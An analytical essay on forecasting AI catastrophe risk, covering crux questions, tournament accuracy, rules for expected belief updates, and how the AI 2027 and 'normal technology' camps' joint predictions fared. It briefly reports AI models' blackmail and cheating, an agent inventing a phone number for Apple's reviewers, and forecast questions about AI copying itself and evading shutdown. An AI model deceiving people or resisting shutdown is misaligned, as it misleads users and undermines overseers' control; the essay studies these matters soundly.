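### The signs that scored highest

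Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and developed four in more detail for forecasts of about an hour. All but one of the questions resolve by 2030.

The table shows a selection, with each group's median answers. The last column gives the median expected change in disagreement across the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Each figure is a separate median, often from a different person, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent.

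| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event; risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event; risk if yes / if no | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that leading AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%; 25% / 22.8% | 1%; 1% / 0.1% | 5.4% less |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5%; 40% / 18.9% | 2%; 0.2% / 0.12% | 2.1% less |
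| Computing needed for top results in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 15%; 32% / 23.1% | 2%; 0.3% / 0.1% | 1.4% less |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30%; 28% / 16.7% | 5%; 1% / 0.02% | 0.6% less |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%; 25% / 25% | 10%; 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% less |
| The US adopts at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | 65%; 20% / 22.9% | 15%; 0.1% / 0.1% | 7.1% more |
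| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%; 6% / 32.4% | 3%; 0.1% / 0.1% | 10.3% more |

The question about evaluators was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, and no other question was best for more than seven. The question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The institute asked it in a quick and a detailed version, and the count of 49 covers both.

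Even so, the expected effect is small. The median pair for this question is a sceptic, alias Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, alias Yael, at 22.9%. If evaluators report these abilities, Yael rises to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so the gap widens from 22.7 points to about 30. If they do not, Yael falls to 19.4% and the gap narrows to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate an expected reduction of 5.35% on a logarithmic scale, which they convert to 1.22 percentage points, but averaging the two gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point.

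Blake is less responsive than most sceptics. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% on a positive finding, but thought there was only a 1% chance of one. The sceptics had little patience with theoretical arguments about what AI might want, and a demonstration would have impressed them far more. Years of progress without these abilities would reassure the concerned group. Either finding would move both groups in the same direction by different amounts, rather than towards a figure in the middle. A negative finding is more likely, and it would lower the concerned group's estimate more.

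### Signs that drive people apart

The question about alignment researchers' estimates would probably widen the gap between the two views instead. The question is whether at least three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah will say that their estimate of the risk has halved. Riley, a concerned participant who started at 30%, would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic at one in a billion, would not move in either case. Both think the researchers will probably not halve their estimates, so Riley will probably end up more worried.

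This was still the concerned group's most informative question resolving by 2030, at 2.4% of the maximum. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, at about 1.2%. Each group therefore expected to learn most from whether people like themselves would change their minds. This was probably because a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust would probably mean there was new evidence that would persuade them too, not because they planned to defer to their peers. A sceptic called Gus said that his reaction to a change among the alignment researchers would depend on why they had changed.

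The groups' other leading questions barely overlapped. The concerned group wanted to know about alignment research, dangerous abilities and a war between major powers. The sceptics were more interested in whether technology capable of killing everyone would exist by 2100, whether an AI would swing an election on its own initiative, and whether a developer would have to shut down an expensive system that had started seeking power. Research that settled one group's main doubts might therefore leave the other group's unresolved.

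Six questions had zero value for the median member of either group. One was about US economic growth, which people often treat as an early sign of transformative AI. Several participants pointed out that growth had been that fast before, such as in the late 1990s. Others did not know whether faster growth would be good or bad news. The questions about mandatory testing of AI systems before release and a partisan split in how Americans rank AI as a priority also scored zero.

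The question that resolves later was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group found it more informative than anything resolving by 2030, at 8.9% of the maximum, but it was also expected to increase disagreement by about 5%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought an AI this useful must be under control, while others thought it must be powerful enough to be dangerous. Opponents could therefore settle a bet on explosive growth and still disagree about whether the result was reassuring.

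A sign can be worth watching for even if its score is low. The sceptics would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters in quick succession, the second far worse than the first. The institute calls such events "red flags". This one scored very low because the median sceptic gave it only a 0.25% chance. Expected movement is the right measure for deciding which question to study next, but someone designing an alarm should care more about how far people would move if the event happened.

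### Looking for better questions

The institute has also tried to find stronger questions by interviewing experts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for events that were reasonably likely and would substantially change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own views.

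To test whether the interviews were worthwhile, McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the resulting questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all the popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. However, the popular questions were easy to beat because the forecasting sites do not aim to find informative questions.

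One of the best questions was whether AI would take over administrative power by 2030. Any of several events would count, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. For the superforecasters, this question scored 3.6% of the maximum, while the best of the popular questions scored 0.3%. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause many deaths and the response would be ineffective.

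As in the adversarial collaboration, the superforecasters responded to concrete harm, whereas the experts also valued questions about whether researchers had managed to align AI. The comparison with the forecasting sites relied on fairly sceptical superforecasters, so it shows which questions would move sceptics. The second score is needed to find which questions would bring sceptics and pessimists together.

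### How far to trust the scores

With only eleven people in each group, one unusual participant could change a ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the original participants, with repeats allowed. The concerned group's highest-ranked questions nearly always stayed near the top. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters beat each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but the order of many weaker questions was mostly noise.

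The institute picked people whose views were far apart and who could explain them well, so the groups did not represent pessimists and optimists in general, either. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters and all of the concerned participants were experts in the field, so differences that look like optimism and pessimism may partly reflect training or social circles.

Participants also disagreed about what some of the events meant. One question asked for four peer-reviewed examples of AI models developing "convergent instrumental subgoals", which are aims, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any other aim. Ume, a concerned participant, thought this would not be very hard to show, and another, Wesley, asked who would judge. The question scored zero with both groups, even though the idea behind it is central to the pessimists' case.

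The question about evaluators had similar problems. A sceptic called James noted that a model might have all three abilities only barely, and might never use them to harm anyone. He also expected a positive finding to make people work harder on safeguards. It would even have reassured some of the concerned participants, since it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time. The two sides may also be giving probabilities for different events, if people who expect danger picture an AI holding out against a powerful government and the others picture one that only technically meets the criteria. Part of their apparent disagreement would then come from the wording.

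Conditional forecasts are hard to make consistently, even for careful people. In their ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group put the risk at 37% if AI caused the two escalating disasters. After spending about an hour on nearly the same question, they put it at 17%, so an event that had raised their estimate of the risk now lowered it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The institute also discarded thirteen sets of answers because they were logically impossible.

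People may mispredict what will change their minds. The concerned group did not expect particular AI policies to change their views much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers had begun to pay attention. Forecasters can ordinarily learn from their mistakes as events unfold, but they get much less feedback on conditional forecasts because only one of the two branches happens. In this case, nobody will know the final answer before 2100.

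The institute also asked participants about each event separately, not in combination. Many of the events would tend to occur together, since if AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, it can probably also write and release better AI. Adding up the scores would therefore count some evidence twice. But several surprises at once might change people's views much more than any one of them would alone.

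## Why near-term observations say little about long-run catastrophe

By the participants' own figures, the best near-term question in the 2023 adversarial collaboration would have closed only about one point of a 20-point gap. Better questions might close more of the gap, but there are general reasons to expect little from any of them. People who disagree about the long run often expect much the same from the next few years. When a result goes against them, they can usually explain it as temporary. Many pessimists also expect the decisive change to come late, perhaps too late for anyone to learn from it.

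### When both sides expect the same events

People who disagree about extinction may still agree about smaller disasters. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a disaster by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. In the institute's earlier work, superforecasters were less worried than experts about human extinction. If the same is true of this panel, the likelihood ratio is about 0.9 (62/70), and such a disaster would be almost no help in deciding which group is right about the long run.

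The Forecasting Research Institute had seen similar agreement in 2022, when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity made forecasts on up to 172 questions, some resolving within a couple of years and others in 2100. Since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the institute offered bonuses to participants who gave persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what others would forecast. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, and that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

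The participants who were most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suspect that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. A pessimist could reply that if AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people, an honest pessimist should make ordinary forecasts for the years before that. The pattern fits both explanations, so it does not help us choose between them.

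### What the tournament's first results revealed

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the results with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

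| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

These ratios are well above 1, and if the four results were independent, they would together favour the specialists' expectations by about 65 to 1. But the results are far from independent, because a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains all four. Even so, they are decent evidence that the specialists had a better idea of how fast AI would improve.

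The specialists could be right about fast progress and still be wrong about whether it leads to extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The two groups were also about equally accurate overall. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected more from new technology than superforecasters did. This made the specialists more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. For example, the median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

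The lack of correlation is only weak evidence that short-run skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Because expecting little change scored well, the test was poorly suited to identifying who would foresee an unprecedented change. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book about superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

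A later survey also found no connection between people's accuracy and when they expected AI to overtake people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who predicted AI's results on five benchmarks and several other measures. Those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later. The two groups' average accuracy scores were nearly the same, at −0.01 and 0.06, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. However, three-quarters of the participants saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, so the survey mostly compared worried people with one another.

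Epoch AI also points out that people can expect high benchmark scores and still expect slow change if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will replace workers. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, differ greatly on how good a guide benchmarks are. A high score in 2025 was therefore not strong evidence against Erdil's view.

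Experts do think the speed of AI progress matters to the risk of catastrophe. In the 2026 survey, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by then. The odds are more than five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, which is a large difference for a near-term signpost.

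But these scenarios are far apart, and most of what people observe before 2030 will fall between them. Even the rapid scenario would leave the median expert at 10%, far from the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. It would also do little to settle an argument between people who both expect rapid progress but disagree about whether anyone can control the result.

### Explaining a result as temporary

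Research on AI is itself a place where the two sides might look for early evidence, since pessimists expect AI systems to speed up the development of their successors. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on this possibility. People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society took part, including Sayash Kapoor and a researcher from the AI Futures Project. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that the participants kept talking past one another because they had different models of how automation works. They describe four:

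| Model | Early on | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI makes research a little faster, perhaps by 20% | AI takes over the remaining tasks, and research becomes 10, 100 and then 1,000 times faster |
| Fizzle | AI makes research a little faster | AI does more and more of the work, but each improvement gives too little help with the next, and abilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | AI takes over some tasks, such as writing code | Tasks that AI cannot do, such as devising new research programmes, limit the overall pace |
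| Expanding pie | AI takes over some tasks | People keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot do, though progress may still be very fast |

Amdahl's law comes from computer science, where it describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

If AI does 60% of the work of AI research ten times as fast, and people do the other 40% at their old pace, research as a whole goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only 2.5 times as fast.

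Someone who knew only that research was going twice as fast could not tell which of the four models was right. Research might be on its way to much higher speeds, as in the explosion model. It could just as well be close to levelling off, or be approaching the limit set by Amdahl's law. Or researchers might have moved on to new tasks, as in the expanding pie model. Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to its codebase doesn't show which model is right either, because AI could take over coding under all four.

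Toner and colleagues conclude that it will be hard to tell in advance from evidence whether AI progress will be fast or slow, because each side can explain why a contrary result will not last. They give the example of AI's difficulty using a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress could answer that the models only lack good software tools and will catch up once they have them.

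The results for 2025 show how hard it is to settle even this small dispute. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, above the survey's median forecast of 60%. The rise seems to support those who blamed the tools, but a sceptic could fairly say it does not prove that AI can use a graphical interface well. Epoch AI notes that a model can do much of OSWorld without using one, and that the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July.

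People who expect slow progress can also explain why AI is taking over more research tasks. They can say that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner. If no serious obstacle has appeared yet, there may be none, or AI may not have reached one.

People risk less by offering such explanations if they don't attach a date. Suppose someone who expects rapid AI progress gives an 80% chance that better tools will fix a particular weakness within two years, while a doubter gives 30%. The evidence will favour the first person by 2.7 to 1 if the weakness disappears in that time, and the doubter by 3.5 to 1 if it remains. Calling a problem temporary can therefore create a good signpost, as long as the person says how long it should last. Setting a date is much harder for an obstacle that nobody has identified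 yet.

Despite their doubts, Toner and colleagues recommend collecting more evidence. In this table of their indicators, a dagger marks those they think are especially feasible to collect now.

| Kind | Especially valuable | Also useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Tasks that take people a long time†; "messy" tasks with vague goals or changing conditions; learning new facts and skills on the fly | | Hard to turn into precise measures |
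| Benchmarks of AI research skills | | Software and hardware engineering†; running experiments†; having ideas; strategy and leadership | Unlike real working conditions |
| Signs inside AI companies | Size and difficulty of tasks given to AI; speed of progress in training methods†; researchers' impressions† | Research spending; hiring and layoffs; which tasks research involves; gap between internal and public models† | Often late, inconsistent or secret |

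Some of these observations would help distinguish the models. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do, that supports the expanding pie model. If companies devote more computing power to experiments designed by AI than to those designed by people, they probably trust AI's judgment about what to study, which would count against the view that this judgment will remain a bottleneck. Measures of progress in training methods matter because AI could do more of the work without speeding up the field.

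The four kinds of research benchmark cover successive levels of skill, from engineering up to strategy and leadership. AI cannot fully automate research until it reaches the highest level, and observers may get little evidence about that level until shortly before that happens. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to reach each level, which could give at least a rough idea of when it will reach the last one. At the time of their report, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels.

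Automating AI research is also different from changing the world outside AI companies. Some workshop participants thought that an AI good enough to do AI research would soon be good at almost everything. Others expected it to need a lot of new data and slow trial and error in each field. Researchers could test this by measuring whether AI systems need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task as they take over more AI research. If the number of examples doesn't fall, society could still have some time to respond after a company automates its research.

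### Predicting the end but not the path

Yudkowsky has long argued that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. In their book, he and Soares illustrate this with an ice cube, explaining that physicists often cannot calculate the exact path, "but we know where almost all paths lead" (quoted in Quirk, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All*). Defenders of the argument also often point out that an amateur playing a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing.

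If this applies to AI, a pessimist can be confident of extinction while making few predictions about next year's models. Critics object that this protects the theory from testing, and Barnett and colleagues put "unfalsifiable" in the title of their essay. If nothing that happens before the catastrophe could count against a theory, people cannot find out that it is wrong in time to act.

The examples also draw on experience, since people have seen many ice cubes melt and many chess programs win, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Quirk notes that the physics analogy suggests almost the certainty of a natural law. Chess also has fixed rules, a winner and a loser, whereas the dispute about AI is partly about whether people and AI systems would be in that kind of contest.

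Someone who can predict an endpoint can usually also say something about the path. Climate scientists who forecast the temperature in 2100 also forecast it for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to look for it next month. Even with the ice cube, we can watch the puddle grow although we can't predict which molecule will come loose next.

The best reply is that a theory can be true even if it yields few predictions about the near future. If the danger begins only when AI becomes strong enough to defeat humanity, both sides expect friendly behaviour before that point, so it should not count for much either way. Pessimists would then have to rely on the quality of their arguments, though people could still test individual steps, such as the claim that training gives AI systems motives that nobody intended. This position is reasonable, but pessimists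 who take it cannot count near-term events as evidence for their theory, since no such event could have counted against it.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem willing to give up near-term observations as evidence entirely, since they cite blackmail and cheating by today's models in support of their case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He recalls someone worried about AI who said he would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", meaning that observations could alarm him but only pure reasoning could reassure him. Carlsmith concluded that evidence does not work that way.

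For a related reason, survival is only weak evidence against a theory that puts most of the risk later. A theory might imply that catastrophe is certain by 2100 but has only a 5% chance of happening before 2031. If humanity is still here at the start of 2031, the likelihood ratio is 0.95, so someone who was 80% confident in the theory should then be about 79% confident. Such a small update takes proper account of the evidence, because the theory made catastrophe before 2031 unlikely.

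Differences over timing may be a large part of the dispute. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director says that the sceptics in the 2023 study gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. These outcomes included extinction, but also a collapse in population along with a large fall in wellbeing. People who expect such an outcome in different centuries have little reason to make different forecasts for 2030.

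People can even expect to become more worried about something that they think will probably turn out fine. Carlsmith gives an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. There will be a sign one mile ahead if and only if there is no waterfall. Only one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You will probably see no sign, and your estimated chance of dying will then rise to 10%. After that, you will probably go over a small waterfall and be safe.

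Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless may find that each new advance makes them more confident it will arrive without showing how dangerous it will be. Their worry should then rise for years before it falls. This holds only if early evidence can't distinguish dangerous AI from harmless AI. Carlsmith expects some early clues and thinks people should work hard to find them, but he accepts that things might look fairly good right up until they go badly wrong.

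### How much a sceptic can expect to learn

In the boat example, the estimate will probably rise, but only from 8% to 10%. Carlsmith states the general limit that nobody should give more than a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will ever become *x* times as large. Someone who now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% should therefore give at most a 10% chance that they will ever put it at 10%.

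The rule follows from the same averaging as in the shopping agent example. If *q* is the chance that the person's estimate ever reaches 10%, those cases contribute at least *q* × 10% to the average, which must equal the present 1%. The other cases cannot contribute less than zero, so *q* is at most 10%. *q* equals 10% only if the estimate would fall to zero in every other case. If the estimate would instead end up at 0.5% in those cases, *q* is just over 5%.

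This restricts the signposts that a sceptic can offer. The more probable a sign is, the less it can raise the estimate. For someone at 1%, the highest possible results are:

| Chance that the sign appears | Highest estimate if it does |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 1.25% |

A sceptic who promises to become seriously worried if certain signs appear must therefore choose signs they consider unlikely. They can make that promise honestly and still expect never to have to keep it. If their estimate is 1% and a sign with a 5% chance of appearing would raise it to 10%, the sign's absence would lower it only to about 0.53%. A pessimist would see nearly every such test leave the sceptic's estimate almost unchanged.

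The rule also applies to a list of signs. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might name six independent warning signs, give each a 10% chance of appearing, and say that any one of them would raise the estimate to 10%. Each claim alone is consistent with the 1% estimate. But there is a 47% chance that at least one sign will appear, so the sceptic's estimate should already be at least 4.7%. An opponent can do this calculation as soon as the list is published and ask the sceptic which number they want to change.

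Carlsmith applies the same check to people who say they will take AI risk seriously once it has conventional academic support, such as a paper in *Nature*. If they think there is a 10% chance of that support appearing, and it would raise their estimate of the risk above 1%, their estimate today cannot consistently be below 0.1%.

Joe Carlsmith made this kind of mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that, if he ever faced machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that things would be all right. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. By his own rule, that a current estimate should equal the average of the estimates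 one expects to hold later, he should have thought an increase that large had less than an even chance of happening.

Pessimists face the same limit in reverse. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe gives survival a 1% chance, so they should give at most a 10% chance that their estimate of catastrophe will ever fall to 90%. Neither extreme sceptics nor extreme pessimists can expect near-term signposts to change their minds much, even if the signposts are excellent.

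The rule limits what people can expect, but they should still change their minds when the evidence arrives. Carlsmith advises people whose old estimate was too low to say "oops" and correct it, even if this makes their earlier self look inconsistent. A surprise can also justify a large change. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 could consistently have planned to raise a 1% estimate of catastrophe as high as 43% if AI won. The medal forecast does not settle whether a win should raise that estimate at all.

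## Writing predictions down in advance, jointly and separately

The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for an Olympiad medal was easy to score because it specified an event and a date. The two camps in the dispute about pace have also written down predictions, once together and otherwise separately. They began the joint attempt by looking for something to disagree about.

### How opponents came to sign the same predictions

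In July 2025, Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, attended the Georgetown workshop whose participants kept talking past one another. Over two days they looked for a near-term question on which the camps held strong and opposite views, and were surprised to find none.

Carlini then brought the group together and wrote the first draft of a statement, based on his conversations with them at the workshop and elsewhere. The others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The finished statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), came out on 12 November 2025. It has eleven points of agreement, five on AI development and six on safety and policy.

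Much of it depends on the term "strong AGI". The signatories use this to mean AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. In Asterisk, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, by about 2035, their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful.

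### Scoring the joint predictions

The table shows the four predictions that are easiest to check.

| Prediction | How firmly the signatories put it | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches or beats human experts on every ability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | "Possible" | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | None of them would be "that surprised" | End of 2029 | Open |
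| Strong AGI has not arrived | "Probably" | Start of 2029 | True so far, but some signatories now have doubts |
| AI can't independently discover new science | "Will not" | Early 2029 | Failed for mathematics, open for experimental science |

The benchmarks include exams, coding tests and tasks from AI research. The signatories thought AI might even master the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, including the third version. When that version launched in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. In November, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on that version with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, though a strict judge might reject the higher score.

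Faulty questions are less of a problem because the signatories defined success as outscoring the best humans under the same rules. A test that rejects correct solutions would penalise both the AI and the humans. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI found many such tests among those it audited in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. However, the comparison requires someone to give the human experts the test.

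Benchmark saturation would not settle the disagreement, because Kapoor and Narayanan think benchmarks are poor measures of real work. They expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The signatories had in mind an AI that books flights as reliably as a human travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't send a customer to London instead of Paris or lie about having made the booking. AI agents in 2026 still make errors of that kind. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded at this arguably harder task, but it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers and lost track of where it had stored its login details. A single run can't establish a failure rate, and the signatories didn't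 specify in their joint statement what rate would count as reliable.

Nobody has built strong AGI, so the third prediction has held so far. But three of the signatories said they agreed with it "only barely". When they signed, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

The prediction about science has fared worst. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, by Live Science (2026), reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof is computer-checked. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

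Whether this refutes the prediction depends on what two of its terms mean. "Independently" might mean that nobody helped between the choice of problem and the proof. The agents appear to have met that standard, unless Buckmaster is right about the method. The word might also mean that AI picks the question and judges whether the answer matters. The agents did not meet that standard, because mathematicians had posed the problem long before.

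"New science" might or might not include mathematics. This matters because a computer can check a proof, which helps agents find out whether an approach has worked. Most research has no such check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a study in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers about AI. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew that the work they were reviewing was by AI and may have preferred their own approach.

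Few readers in November 2025 would have thought the prediction allowed for AI solving a problem like Navier–Stokes within a year, so it is fairest to say that it failed for mathematics. But its failure counts against both camps, since both signed it.

### What the hedges cost

The signatories said firmly, but without an exact date, that most existing benchmarks would saturate "in the next few years". When they named benchmarks and dates, they said only that saturation was "possible", so they would not have been wrong about 2028 even if AI had stalled in 2026. The prediction about flights is just as safe, because nobody said they would be surprised if AI *could* book them reliably.

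Joint drafting encourages this, since every signatory has to accept every sentence. The agreed wording can hide large differences. Suppose one signatory privately gave a 90% chance that the benchmarks would saturate by 2028, and another gave 55%. Both could sign a sentence calling it likely. If the benchmarks didn't saturate by then, the evidence would favour the second signatory's view by 4.5 to 1 (45% to 10%), but a reader of the statement would mark both equally wrong.

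A joint document could avoid this by printing each signatory's probability next to the shared sentence. The statement comes closest to this where it gives the *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI. Those dates turned out to be among its most useful parts, because readers can see how much each author's estimate has changed since.

### What became of the promised metrics

The signatories ended by calling for metrics that would show which of their two futures was coming, and said they were already working on some together. A year later, no joint metrics seem to have appeared. AI Futures Project's list of posts up to October 2026 includes forecasts, policy proposals and a new scenario, but nothing written with the other camp.

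The nearest thing is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which ran the app experiment and the study of research papers. Its members differ in what they expect from AI. They include Kapoor, Narayanan and Helen Toner, who led the report on the Georgetown workshop, but none of the *AI 2027* authors. CRUX tests agents on a few long, messy tasks in real conditions and studies in detail what they did. It is still looking for "adversarial collaborators" to join its core team. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced their own research organisation to gather evidence on AI's ability to improve itself and on the obstacles that slow its effects.

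The *AI 2027* team has meanwhile been refining different measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they have come to doubt their main one, the length of coding task that AI can complete, because nobody knows how long the tasks must be before AI can replace a programmer. They added as measures AI companies' revenue and *uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up people's work.

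Each camp therefore measures what is important under its own theory. The *AI 2027* team watches for acceleration inside AI companies, and CRUX watches for failures on tasks that are hard to specify or check. Both camps could get the results they expect without settling their disagreement.

The camps may be able to see a difference before strong AGI arrives. Steve Newman, a member of CRUX, wrote that the two views do not diverge until then. Lifland objected in a comment on Second Thoughts that this would mean there could be no earlier evidence for either view. He expects plenty of evidence, but worries that people won't change their minds because none of it will be obviously conclusive. Newman changed his sentence to say that the views do not diverge "much".

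### The AI 2027 team grades itself

A team that writes its predictions alone doesn't need wording that its opponents would accept. *AI 2027* contains enough dates and figures for its team to compare it with what happened. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

Some of the results were:

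| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged first within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. The mean of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. They were grading their own scenario, so it is some reassurance that they chose the method that made it look less accurate. They also disclosed an error in a graph published with the scenario. Progress on the length of coding tasks was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but 104%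 of the pace in the model the graph was meant to represent.

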